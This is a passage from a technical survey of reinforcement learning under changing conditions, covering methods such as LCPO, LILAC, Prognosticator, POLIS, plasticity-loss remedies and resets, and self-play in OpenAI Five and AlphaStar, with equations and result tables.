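| 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.70 | None | 0.70 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.56 |

Widening the range from 10% to 30% either side of normal makes the robot slower everywhere, including on normal ground. With the widest range, the best speed is one at which the robot falls in a quarter of the conditions, because running slowly enough never to fall would earn only 0.50. Domain randomisation maximises the average, so it doesn't guarantee acceptable performance in the worst conditions.

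Experiments that penalise unsafe behaviour directly have shown more clearly how caution reduces reward. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to stay under a speed limit while repeatedly losing and regaining legs. One agent combined PPO with EWC, which protects important weights. Another used the same combination but also lost 5 points of reward for each unit of safety cost. On a two-legged running robot, the penalty cut speeding by 94% and reward by 20%. Some of that lost reward is unavoidable, because the reward is mainly for speed.

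The penalty hurt task performance far more when a robot arm had to close taps, push buttons and shut drawers without tipping a coffee mug. It reduced the safety cost by 81%, but the success rate fell from 88% to 14%. An arm that hardly moves rarely tips a mug, but it also rarely completes its task. These agents kept learning throughout, so the results measure the effect of caution itself, not of domain randomisation.

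A policy with memory may need to be cautious only at first. If the running robot can sense its feet slipping, it can start slowly, estimate the grip and then speed up. Training in many different conditions rewards this, because no single speed suits them all. But domain randomisation usually keeps conditions fixed within an episode, so the policy never practises detecting a change partway through. Run and Ding therefore treat domain randomisation separately from nonstationarity, pointing out that a model can generalise well to new fixed tasks and still fail when a task changes during an episode.

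### When the agent can observe the context

A policy that observes the regime still has to learn what to do in each one. In the trap grid, the network received the mode as an input but forgot the old route. Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO), which recovered almost instantly there, is an on-policy method that learns from new data while limiting changes to the policy in earlier contexts that differ from the current one.

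LCPO stores a reservoir of past states and contexts, $B_a$. At each update it collects a batch of new experience, $B_r$, and selects from the reservoir only samples whose context is clearly different from the batch's. If the context is wind, for example, it selects samples whose wind differs from the recent average by more than a threshold. Calling this selection $W(B_a,B_r)$, it then solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta;B_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\theta_0,\theta;\,W(B_a,B_r)\big) \le c_{\text{anchor}}$$

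The loss $\mathcal{L}$ makes rewarded actions in the new data more likely and encourages some exploration. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far an update would move the action probabilities in the selected states from those of the current policy $\theta_0$. CLEAR's policy-cloning loss uses the same kind of distance. If an update would move the probabilities too far, LCPO keeps halving it until the constraint holds.

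The agent does not use the old samples to learn which actions were good. Hamadanian and colleagues also avoid training it to repeat its past actions, because it may have taken them before it had learned the task. Instead, LCPO limits how much each update can change what the current policy would do in the old states, but small changes can add up over many updates. If a context ends before the agent has mastered it, the constraint also preserves a partly learned policy.

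LCPO only has to determine whether two contexts are far apart, which is easier than dividing time into regimes. When Hamadanian and colleagues ran a change-point detector on a smoothly varying context, slightly increasing its sensitivity produced 34 change points, none of them meaningful. LCPO also needs little memory. In simulated control tasks with 8 to 20 million samples, it performed well with a reservoir of as few as 500 samples, although more complicated contexts would probably require more.

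The most realistic test used the online service in which an agent decides when to send a slow request to a second server. The context was the incoming workload, taken from a day of traffic on a company's production servers. The table shows tail latency, which measures how long the slowest requests take, so lower is better. The oracle trained offline on all contexts and could replay them as often as needed, and its figures are for the best of four versions. The "±" values are 95% confidence ranges over ten runs.

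| Agent | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO, three distance thresholds | 1,048 to 1,076 | 586 to 617 |
| A2C | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| SAC | 1,854 ± 245 | 644 ± 27 |
| Best oracle | 984 | 509 |

On the first workload, LCPO came within 7% to 9% of the oracle, while A2C's average was 74% higher than the oracle's. But A2C's runs varied so much that its range reaches LCPO's results. On the second workload, one of the three LCPO versions did worse than A2C and the ranges overlap, so neither method is clearly better. The threshold made little difference on either workload, even though about 27 times as many samples counted as different under the most permissive setting as under the strictest.

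The oracle is a fixed policy that takes the context as input, and it had the lowest latency on both workloads. One network could therefore handle the whole day's traffic, and the online agents' higher latencies came from having to learn from each moment once, in order. LCPO can't be used when the agent can't measure the context directly or when the agent's actions influence the context.

### When the context is hidden

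Sometimes the agent has to infer the context from its effects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) assume that hidden parameters $z$ set the dynamics and rewards of each episode and change between episodes according to some pattern. Adding $z$ to the state would make the problem stationary, so their method, LILAC, learns to estimate $z$ and predict its next value.

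LILAC adds three networks to SAC. An encoder reads a finished episode $\tau^i$ and estimates its $z^i$. A decoder uses that estimate to predict the episode's transitions and rewards, which forces $z^i$ to capture what was particular about the episode. A recurrent network, which has a memory, predicts $z^i$ from earlier episodes. The three train together to maximise

$$\sum_i\left[\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1},r_t\,|\,s_t,a_t;z^i) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z^i|\tau^i)\,\|\,p(z^i|z^{i-1})\big)\right]$$

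The first term rewards accurate predictions within each episode. The second penalises estimates that differ from those expected from the previous episode, so the sequence of estimates becomes easier to predict.

The policy and the value estimates receive $z$ as an input. When LILAC trains on a stored episode, it uses that episode's own estimate of $z$, so data from different regimes no longer contradict each other. An old reward remains correct for the context in which the agent earned it. Replay slowed adaptation for the taxi that couldn't see the bridge, but here it can protect old behaviour without that delay. At the start of a new episode, the agent has no data from it yet, so it acts on the predicted $z$.

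One test shows why prediction helps. A robot arm has to reach an unseen target that moves 0.5 radians around a circle of radius 0.1 after each episode. The best policy that ignores the movement reaches for the centre and misses by 0.1. An agent that learned the last target perfectly and reached for it again would miss by 0.05. If the target moved more than about 1.05 radians per episode, reaching for the last target would be worse than reaching for the centre. An agent that predicts the movement can reach the target at any of these speeds.

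Xie and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than SAC and PPO in all four test environments, which included a running robot with changing wind and a walking robot with changing loads. SAC and PPO both converged to an averaged policy. A fourth method, SLAC, was designed to infer the conditions from the first steps of each episode, but it had little success. LILAC performed similarly at target speeds from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, and it did as well as SAC when the target was fixed. Each method had only three runs.

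These patterns were easy to predict. LILAC also assumes that the context never changes during an episode, and it keeps its initial prediction of $z$ throughout, even if the first few steps show that the prediction is wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest updating the estimate during the episode.

### Learning from the history without changing weights

In-context reinforcement learning keeps the policy's parameters $\theta$ fixed and adapts only through its memory. The policy $\pi_\theta(a|o,C)$ receives the current observation $o$ and a record $C$ of earlier observations, actions and rewards. One method, algorithm distillation, trains a network to predict the actions in recorded histories of another agent learning a task. These actions tend to improve over each history, so the network has to learn how to improve from experience.

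Run and Ding describe many such systems as approximating a belief about the hidden regime $\xi$:

$$b(\xi) \propto p(\xi)\prod_{(o,a,r,o')\in C} p_\xi(o',r\,|\,o,a)$$

For each regime, this method multiplies together how well the regime explains each step in the record. It assumes that every step came from the same regime, so an agent that has learned to reason this way can be very slow to notice a change of regime.

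Assuming that the regime never changes can make an agent slow to respond when it does. Suppose the agent in the two-regime illustration receives a signal after each episode that identifies the regime correctly 90% of the time. It should take A or B only if it is more than 70% sure of the regime, and otherwise take the safe action. After 20 signals in a row for the first regime, an agent that makes this assumption needs 20 contrary signals just to rate the two regimes equally likely.

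An agent that expects a 5% chance of a switch between episodes reacts much faster. After one contrary signal, it gives the first regime a 64% chance for the next episode and temporarily plays safe because it is uncertain. After two, it gives the second regime an 80% chance and takes B. When nothing has changed, this caution loses it a little reward, because a single wrong signal makes it play safe for an episode.

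Both agents are fixed policies with memory, and they differ only in their assumptions about change. A network therefore has to learn such assumptions from its training data. Run and Ding suggest checking whether the data include cases in which useful evidence becomes misleading and the agent is rewarded for changing its behaviour. If every training history comes from one fixed task, a longer memory can slow adaptation by adding more old evidence.

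Changing which memories the network receives is also risky. Retrieving the most similar past experiences can bring back ones from the wrong regime, and retrieving the highest-reward ones can favour behaviour that no longer works. A summary may leave out the one event that revealed a change. Run and Ding recommend testing every memory method on one case where the agent should discard old evidence and another where it should reuse old evidence. Both are needed because a method that always uses recent evidence passes the first test, and one that keeps everything can pass the second.

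Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can achieve nearly the best possible dynamic regret with fixed weights. They construct one that adapts to change by internally forgetting old information and restarting, as Wei and Luo's MASTER does, and its regret bound has the same main term as MASTER's. By contrast, if a transformer is trained to imitate LinUCB, an algorithm for fixed environments, its regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

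The full bound also has very large terms for imperfect training. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the total reward available in a 1,000-step run only with more than a million training runs and a network layer of about ten billion units. The proof shows what such a network can represent, but it doesn't explain how a network of practical size could learn it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, trained transformers matched or outperformed the expert algorithms they were compared with.

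Evidence from more complex environments is more limited. Run and Ding describe as a proof of concept the work of Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in which a transformer tuned with reinforcement learning adapted to changing grid worlds. They also cite studies in which language models with fixed weights often needed summaries of past results, or help from a conventional algorithm, to explore reliably. In their view, many published tests measure only whether an agent can handle a new task, not whether it recovers after the task changes.

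### Forecasting the next period

An agent can train for the conditions it expects next, instead of adapting to the present or covering every period at once. Prognosticator, the method introduced in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020), does this without modelling the environment. It estimates how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to those estimates and trains the policy to maximise the value the curve predicts for the next few episodes.

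The agent didn't use the candidate policy $\pi$ in those episodes, so the method has to correct for the policy $\beta_i$ that it did use:

$$\hat J_i(\pi) = \sum_t \left(\prod_{l=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_l|s_l)}{\beta_i(a_l|s_l)}\right)\gamma^t r_t$$

Each reward counts for more if the candidate would have been more likely to take the actions that led to it. When the curve is a least-squares fit, the forecast is a weighted sum of these estimates, $\sum_i \zeta_i \hat J_i(\pi)$, and some of the weights $\zeta_i$ can be negative. The table shows this calculation for a straight line fitted to four episodes with invented returns.

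| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Average | Forecast for episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the forecast | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| Policy A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Policy B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |

Policy A did better in every past episode, so any method that gives past data only positive weights would choose it. This includes training on all the data equally and training on the newest data alone. The forecast favours policy B because B is improving while A is getting worse. It gives old results negative weight, so B's poor early results count in B's favour.

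Chandak and colleagues tested this on three simulated problems: giving insulin to a patient whose sensitivity to it oscillates, recommending items to a user with seasonal interests, and reaching a moving goal. They compared two versions of Prognosticator with an agent that used only its newest experience and another that weighted all its experience equally. On the recommendation problem, all the agents did about equally well when nothing changed. As the changes became faster, both comparison agents fell behind, and the one that used all its experience fell further behind. Both versions of Prognosticator held up better on the recommendation and moving-goal problems.

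The insulin problem was harder because doses can take any value, which makes the corrections for past policies very noisy. On this problem, the basic version of Prognosticator did no better than the agent that weighted all its past data equally. A second version, which gives more weight to episodes that the candidate policy would have been likely to produce, performed well at every speed of change.

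*Lifelong Hyper-Policy Optimization with Multiple Importance Sampling Regularization* (Liotet, Vidaich and colleagues, 2022) introduces POLIS, which instead learns a function that takes the current time as input and outputs the parameters of the policy to use at that moment. The function can stay fixed while the policy it outputs changes, although POLIS retrains the function every 50 steps. Training maximises the estimated future return plus the return over recent steps, minus a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate.

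The recent return is meant to stop the agent from raising the future estimate without getting any better in the future. The estimate divides by the probability that the agent's function would have produced its past behaviour, so the agent could otherwise raise the estimate by assigning a low probability to good past behaviour. The uncertainty penalty discourages policies that differ greatly from past ones, so the method changes its behaviour over time only if the expected gain is large enough.

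### How extrapolation fails

Forecasting relies on past patterns continuing. Prognosticator requires every policy's performance to change smoothly, and it can't predict a sudden break. If the motorway has given a reward of 10 on every trip so far, a fitted curve predicts another 10, even if the bridge is about to close.

A smooth change can also reverse. Suppose returns fall from 10 to 8, 6 and 4, then recover to 6. The straight-line forecast from the first four returns is 2, which is further from 6 than either the last value, 4, or the average, 7. Chandak and colleagues used curves made of waves in their experiments. These curves can represent a cycle, but the agent needs enough data to estimate it.

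Forecasting also amplifies noise. If each of the four past estimates has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $0.25\sigma^2$. A straight-line forecast has variance $1.5\sigma^2$ for the next episode and $6.3\sigma^2$ for four episodes ahead. The trend has to be strong enough to outweigh this extra error, or the agent will follow patterns that aren't there.

Liotet and colleagues tested POLIS and Prognosticator on controlling a dam, where an agent releases water each day to meet demand without causing a flood. They included a version of POLIS that ignores time but also retrains every 50 steps. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of returns over three runs, in thousands, for three rainfall patterns. Returns closer to zero are better.

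| Method | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLIS | −2.2 ± 0.2 | −1.5 ± 0.0 | −3.2 ± 0.2 |
| Same method, ignoring time | −2.2 ± 0.1 | −1.5 ± 0.0 | −3.2 ± 0.2 |
| Prognosticator, basic | −2.6 ± 0.4 | −5.2 ± 5.1 | −3.8 ± 0.7 |
| Prognosticator, reweighted | −5.5 ± 4.3 | −8.5 ± 9.7 | −8.4 ± 4.2 |
| Newest experience only | −5.1 ± 3.2 | −1.4 ± 0.2 | −4.1 ± 0.5 |

Making the policy depend on time did not improve performance here. POLIS did no harm, as its uncertainty penalty is meant to ensure, but the Prognosticator variants did worse on average, and their results were very uneven. The variant that had been best for the insulin problem did worse than the basic one on all three patterns.

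With settings chosen on data from 2009 to 2012, POLIS had mixed results trading euros against dollars. From 2013 to 2016, it did about as well as the version that ignores time, and as well as or better than the other methods. From 2017 to 2020, it did worse than every method except the version that ignores time. When Liotet and colleagues instead chose the settings using the two test periods, POLIS nearly caught up in the later one. A real trader couldn't have done this, because the best settings were only apparent afterwards.

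POLIS clearly beat the other methods on an artificial price series, but this is weaker evidence for forecasting than it seems. Each price was 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, so the rule behind the series never changed. A fixed policy that saw the current price could have profited by buying below zero and selling above it.

Whether the dam problem is nonstationary depends on what the agent observes. Rainfall followed a yearly pattern, but Liotet and colleagues withheld the day of the year from the agent to make the problem nonstationary. If the agent observed the date, the season would be an observed context that returns every year, and the agent could learn one fixed policy for all seasons without extrapolating.

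## Lasting effects of shifting data on the network

Whether an agent deletes old data or uses all of it to learn one policy for every period, it usually keeps training the same network. Old data can still affect the network through its weights long after the agent stops using that data. The network may fit its latest data almost perfectly but do worse in new situations, or it may learn new things more slowly than an untrained network would.

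### Good training results, worse test results

Igl and colleagues demonstrated the first effect with image recognition, where they could control the data exactly. They trained a network for 2,500 passes (epochs) through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. They altered the data for the first 1,000 epochs and used the full, correct set for the other 1,500.

In one version, they started with a small fraction of the images and added more after every epoch, loosely imitating a policy that reaches new states as it improves. In another, every image started with a wrong label, and they corrected a few labels after each epoch. In the last, they also phased out wrong labels, but redrew the remaining ones at random every epoch.

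| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing set of images | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but the one that started with few images made 58% more errors on new images than the one trained on unaltered data. Its training labels were correct throughout, so incorrect labels can't explain the extra errors.

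This isn't catastrophic forgetting, because the network did worse on its final task, not on an earlier one. It also differs from loss of plasticity in the narrow sense, since the network had no trouble fitting the new data. (Some researchers use "loss of plasticity" for both problems.)

### The legacy feature hypothesis

Igl and colleagues propose that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are useful for the new data, even when better ones exist. For example, suppose the first few images of ships all have blue backgrounds. The network may learn to detect blue instead of the shape of a hull. Blue backgrounds still help identify ships in the full dataset, so later training may never replace this feature.

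If this is right, old features should do the most harm when they are partly useful, because features that are useless for the new data get replaced and good ones do no damage. Igl and colleagues tested this by training networks for 700 epochs on altered data and then 800 on the full set. They varied the share of unaltered data in the first phase, and measured how useful the resulting features were by retraining only the network's last layer on the full set.

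The network's final accuracy fell markedly when the first-phase features gave an accuracy of about 60%, but hardly at all when they gave about 30%. The networks with partly useful features also eventually relied on more features, as the hypothesis predicts. A general loss of the ability to learn explains these results poorly, because the least useful first phases did little harm. If the same holds in reinforcement learning, an earlier regime that resembles the current one could do more lasting damage than a completely different one.

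### Iterated Relearning

The damaged networks still labeled their training images well, so a new network could learn from those labels. Igl and colleagues trained fresh networks on these labels instead of the true ones, and the fresh networks reached the test accuracy of a network trained on unaltered data.

Iterated Relearning (ITER) applies this to reinforcement learning:

1. Train an agent, the teacher, in the usual way.
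2. Create a student network with new random weights.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's action probabilities and value estimates on the data the teacher collects.
4. Replace the teacher with the student and repeat.

The student minimises

$$\alpha_\pi\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}\big) + \alpha_V\big(V_{\text{teacher}}-V_{\text{student}}\big)^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$$

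averaged over the states that the teacher visits. The last two terms are ordinary losses for learning a policy and a value function from rewards, corrected for the fact that the teacher chose the actions. During each round, $\alpha_\pi$ and $\alpha_V$ fall to zero, so the student gradually moves from copying the teacher to learning from rewards. In the main experiments, the teacher kept learning while the student trained on the same batches. This needs no extra experience and no replay buffer, but the student's data still shift a little.

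Adding ITER to PPO improved returns in Multiroom, where an agent has to cross up to four rooms in a new layout each episode, and the gain was larger with more rooms. Igl and colleagues also trained agents on 500 levels of each of six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically, and tested them on new levels. ITER raised the average test score. In BigFish, it improved results on both the training levels and the new ones, while in Climber it improved results only on new levels, as in the image experiment.

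All the ProcGen agents used weight decay, a standard way to discourage overfitting by keeping weights small, so weight decay doesn't remove the problem. However, training a fresh network to copy another of the same design can improve test results even when the data never change, so ITER's gains may not come entirely from removing the effects of shifting data.

### From primacy bias to loss of plasticity

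*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme test, a SAC agent collected 100 transitions on a simulated four-legged robot and made 100,000 updates on them before continuing normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions. By then, the first 100 made up about 0.01% of its buffer, so deleting them would have changed almost nothing.

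In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. To test whether the data or the network was the cause, Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and newly initialized weights. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later research moved from explanations based on early overfitting to ones based on measurable changes in the network, such as inactive units and growing weights. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues found such changes in Rainbow agents trained on a repeating cycle of Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit. On each return to a game, the agent usually learned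 more slowly and reached a lower score, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. Its replay buffer held only a small part of a visit, so most of the time it was training entirely on the current game, but this recent data didn't restore its ability to learn.

On the agent's tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although its errors had grown. The weights of an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames still changed 75% as much. The network used rectified linear units, which output $\max(0,x)$. A unit that outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so those weights stop changing. In the last hidden layers, fewer than 1% of units still had a non-zero output.

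Abbas and colleagues replaced each unit's output with a pair:

$$\mathrm{CReLU}(x) = \big[\max(0,x),\ \max(0,-x)\big]$$

One of the two is always active unless $x$ is exactly zero. With this change, the agent learned each game at least as well on later visits as on the first. But it still forgot the games between visits and had to relearn them, so restoring plasticity doesn't prevent forgetting.

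The agent lost plasticity when it cycled through versions of Breakout, but showed little sign of this with versions of Freeway or Space Invaders. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) cites earlier work by Dohare and colleagues (2021), in which networks trained on a series of tasks became worse at learning with each additional task. *AltNet* also reports that the cause is still unknown. Lyle and colleagues (2023) found counterexamples to every proposed indicator, including inactive units and large weights.

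### Giving newer samples more weight

In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the problem is the dilution of new data in a growing replay buffer. If the agent keeps everything, the newest of $k$ equal rounds makes up only $1/k$ of the buffer. Suppose the network has already minimised its error on the older data. At the start of the next round, the gradient is then

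$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \text{(effect of changed targets)}$$

New data therefore contribute a tenth as much to the gradient in round 1,000 as in round 100. The second term comes from bootstrapping and needn't shrink similarly. It is zero only for the last step of an episode, where there is no later value to estimate. The theorem shows that new data contribute less over time, but not that the whole gradient shrinks.

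Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, samples transitions in proportion to

$$w_i = \max\left(w_{\min},\ 1-\frac{\text{age}_i}{T}\right)$$

The SAC experiments use $T$ = 80,000 steps and $w_{\min}$ = 0.1. In a buffer of a million transitions, the newest 72,000 then supply about 30% of the training samples, compared with 7% under uniform sampling.

On a difficult task, teaching a simulated humanoid to run, this raised the average return from 190 to 229. The gain was 25% with one update per step and 30% with five. It also beat three methods that modify the network. The best result came from combining it with one of these, Shrink and Perturb, which moves all weights partway towards random values. Giving older data more weight did worse than uniform sampling.

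Not every way of favouring recent data helped:

| Sampling rule | Average return |
|---|---|
| Linear decay | 229.0 ± 37.4 |
| Uniform | 190.5 ± 8.0 |
| Exponential decay, $e^{-\text{age}}$ | 187.0 ± 29.9 |
| Squared decay, $(1-\text{age}/T)^2$ | 132.9 ± 11.1 |

All the decay rules have a minimum weight. Wu and colleagues conclude that reducing the weight of old data too sharply makes learning unstable, but another explanation seems possible from their formulas. If age is counted in steps, the exponential rule gives every transition more than two steps old the same minimum weight, so it is almost identical to uniform sampling. Under the squared rule, the weight starts rising again once age exceeds $T$, and a transition of age $3T$ would have four times the weight of a new one. Unless the code prevents this, the worst result in the table comes from favouring old data.

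Maheshwari and colleagues provide clearer evidence that favouring recent data can hurt performance. Their agent's returns fell noticeably when they reduced its buffer from the newest million transitions to the newest 400,000. The environment's rules were fixed, so the discarded data were still accurate.

The tests of Sample Weight Decay also used tasks with fixed rules. If an old regime returned, the method would give only the minimum weight to any data from that regime still in the buffer, while a recency window would not use that data at all.

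### Resetting the weights

Changing the mix of data doesn't directly undo what earlier training did to the weights. Nikishin and colleagues instead reset some or all of the network to random values at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. This raised three agents' typical scores on Atari games and simulated robots by 26% to 34%. Performance fell after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps because the agent could relearn from its stored data. Periodically emptying the buffer greatly hurt performance.

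The benefit of resets depends on how much the agent reuses its data. Resets more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step, but they can hurt when there are few updates. The table shows some of Maheshwari and colleagues' results for simulated robots. The results are averaged over all of training, so they include the temporary drops.

| Robot | Updates per step | SAC | SAC with full resets | AltNet |
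|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1 | 614 | 527 | 656 |
| Hopper | 1 | 157 | 154 | 216 |
| Quadruped | 1 | 377 | 568 | 618 |
| Quadruped | 4 | 241 | 686 | 702 |

AltNet avoids most of the temporary drops by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from that network's experience and a shared buffer. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the acting network and the other takes over, so a newly reset network never acts before it has trained. Shrinking both networks until their combined size matched that of the single SAC network made little difference, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain.

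PPO's performance collapsed after full resets because it had no stored data to relearn from. AltNet nearly doubled PPO's return on a simulated four-legged robot because the reset network could learn from the acting network's new experience before taking over. To remove the damage without losing the agent's skill, a reset therefore requires either stored data or another trained network, as in AltNet and ITER.

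### Resets that keep more of the network

In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) try to restore plasticity while changing the weights as little as possible. A layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Han and colleagues measure this unevenness by $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, which is zero when the layer stretches every direction by a factor of exactly 1. They prove that keeping it small limits several problems linked to loss of plasticity, including inactive units. FIRE then looks for the closest matrix with no unevenness:

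$$\min_{\tilde W}\ \|W-\tilde W\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde W^\top\tilde W = I$$

The solution is $\tilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$. To save computation, FIRE approximates it by dividing $W$ by its overall size and repeating $X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5XX^\top X$ a few times. For example, if a layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, five repetitions change these factors to about 1.00 and 0.98. The directions stay the same, whereas a full reset would replace them with random ones.

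Han and colleagues applied FIRE once, halfway through training, on three Atari games and three humanoid tasks. It matched or outperformed both full resets and Shrink and Perturb, and added less than 1% to training time. They chose those Atari games because earlier work had found severe plasticity loss in them, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. They also assumed in their tests that the agent still has its past data.

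Other methods reset individual units. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) resets each unit by an amount that depends on how useful it is. In a test with 400 million steps and repeated changes in friction, it was the only method that both avoided a collapse in performance and regained its peak after each change.

### When a reset does more harm than good

Resetting a network can erase more useful knowledge than it helps the network gain. Han and colleagues trained a small language model on one set of text and then on a mixture of that set and another. Although the model had lost some plasticity, resetting it completely before the second stage gave worse results than continuing without a reset.

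Frequent resets can also limit how good an agent becomes. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that in a simulated reaching task that runs without restarts, resetting the networks every 10,000 or 20,000 steps helped at first but later prevented higher performance. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) finds that the effect of resets varies between environments and warns that they can permanently disrupt useful parts of a network. The length of ITER's copying period is similarly hard to choose. In a box-moving puzzle, a period that was long enough early in training was too short once the policy became more complex, but doubling it from the start slowed learning.

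Keeping the replay buffer after resetting the network works well only if the buffer's data is still accurate. If a robot's motors have permanently weakened, a reset network that trains on the old buffer will relearn how to control the undamaged robot. Clearing only the buffer removes the outdated data but leaves its effects in the network's weights, while also resetting the weights leaves the agent with almost nothing to learn from. AltNet's arrangement suggests a compromise, in which the old network keeps acting while a new one trains only on data collected after the change.

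If the old regime might return, the fresh network should also be trained to copy the old network's behaviour on stored observations from that regime, provided the old network still performs well in it.

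## When the learner's own progress changes its data: self-play and language models

In most of the tests so far, something outside the agent changed its conditions, such as a weaker motor or a new task. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so each improvement also changes its opponent. Similarly, when a language model trains on its own writing, its data change whenever its weights do. Designers have more control over these changes than over a weaker motor, because they can store earlier versions of the agent, or earlier prompts, and reuse them later.

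### Why answering the latest opponent goes in circles

Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock, and each later version is the best reply to the one before. The versions then cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Each one wins every game against its predecessor, so a designer who tests only against the previous version sees what looks like steady improvement, even though the third version always loses to the first and the fourth is identical to the first.

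In fictitious play, each version is instead the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. If the agent starts with rock and keeps its current move when two moves are equally good, the next three versions play paper, the next six scissors and the next nine rock. The table shows the calculated mix of moves so far and how much an opponent could win per round against an agent that drew its moves from that mix.

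| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.300 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.130 |
| 109 | 26% | 33% | 41% | 0.083 |
| 2,971 | 32% | 33% | 35% | 0.015 |

The mix approaches a third of each move, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) notes that this convergence holds for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

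The simple cycle of rock, paper and scissors also averages a third of each move, but only because the game is symmetrical. If rock scored 2 for beating scissors, the equilibrium would be half paper and a quarter each of rock and scissors. The simple cycle would still average a third of each move, and an opponent that always played rock would win a third of a point per round against that mix. Replies to the historical average would approach the new equilibrium.

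Only the average of the versions becomes hard to beat. The 2,971st version is the last of 132 in a row that all play scissors, and rock beats every one of them. A designer who wants the equilibrium has to pick a stored version at random for each game, or train a network to imitate the whole collection. The equilibrium is also a cautious time-invariant policy, because it scores zero on average against every opponent. Against the opponent from the first section that plays rock 60% of the time, it still scores zero, while paper would score 0.4.

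Storing past opponents has an advantage over storing past transitions. When an agent plays a new game against an old opponent, it faces an earlier environment but acts with its current policy, so the data cover the old regime and are still on-policy.

### OpenAI Five

The best-known self-play systems of 2019 trained against a mix of old and new opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 over ten months. It used PPO and played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

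In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, partly to find out whether unusual strategies could exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it. Opponents abandoned many of these games, but it won 99.0% of those they finished. This is good evidence that the agent was robust, but weak evidence for the 80–20 split, since Berner and colleagues say that they set many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

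The game itself also changed during training, because its publisher released new versions and the team kept adding features. Retraining from scratch each time would have cost too much. Berner and colleagues instead used what they call surgery, which converts the old network into one that fits the new inputs or design. Where possible, the new policy $\hat\pi$ starts with exactly the same behaviour as the old policy $\pi$:

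$$\hat\pi(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

They performed more than 20 of these conversions and moved to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. Surgery preserves useful behaviour through a change, but the agent still has to learn whatever the new rules require.

### AlphaStar's league

In AlphaStar, the system that Vinyals and colleagues built for the strategy game StarCraft II, the main agents played past versions in proportion to how often those versions beat them. For example, if three past versions win 60%, 30% and 10% of their games against an agent, it plays them in those proportions, whereas a uniform choice would give each a third. The main agents also played some games against current main agents.

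Vinyals and colleagues compared these choices in a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
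| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
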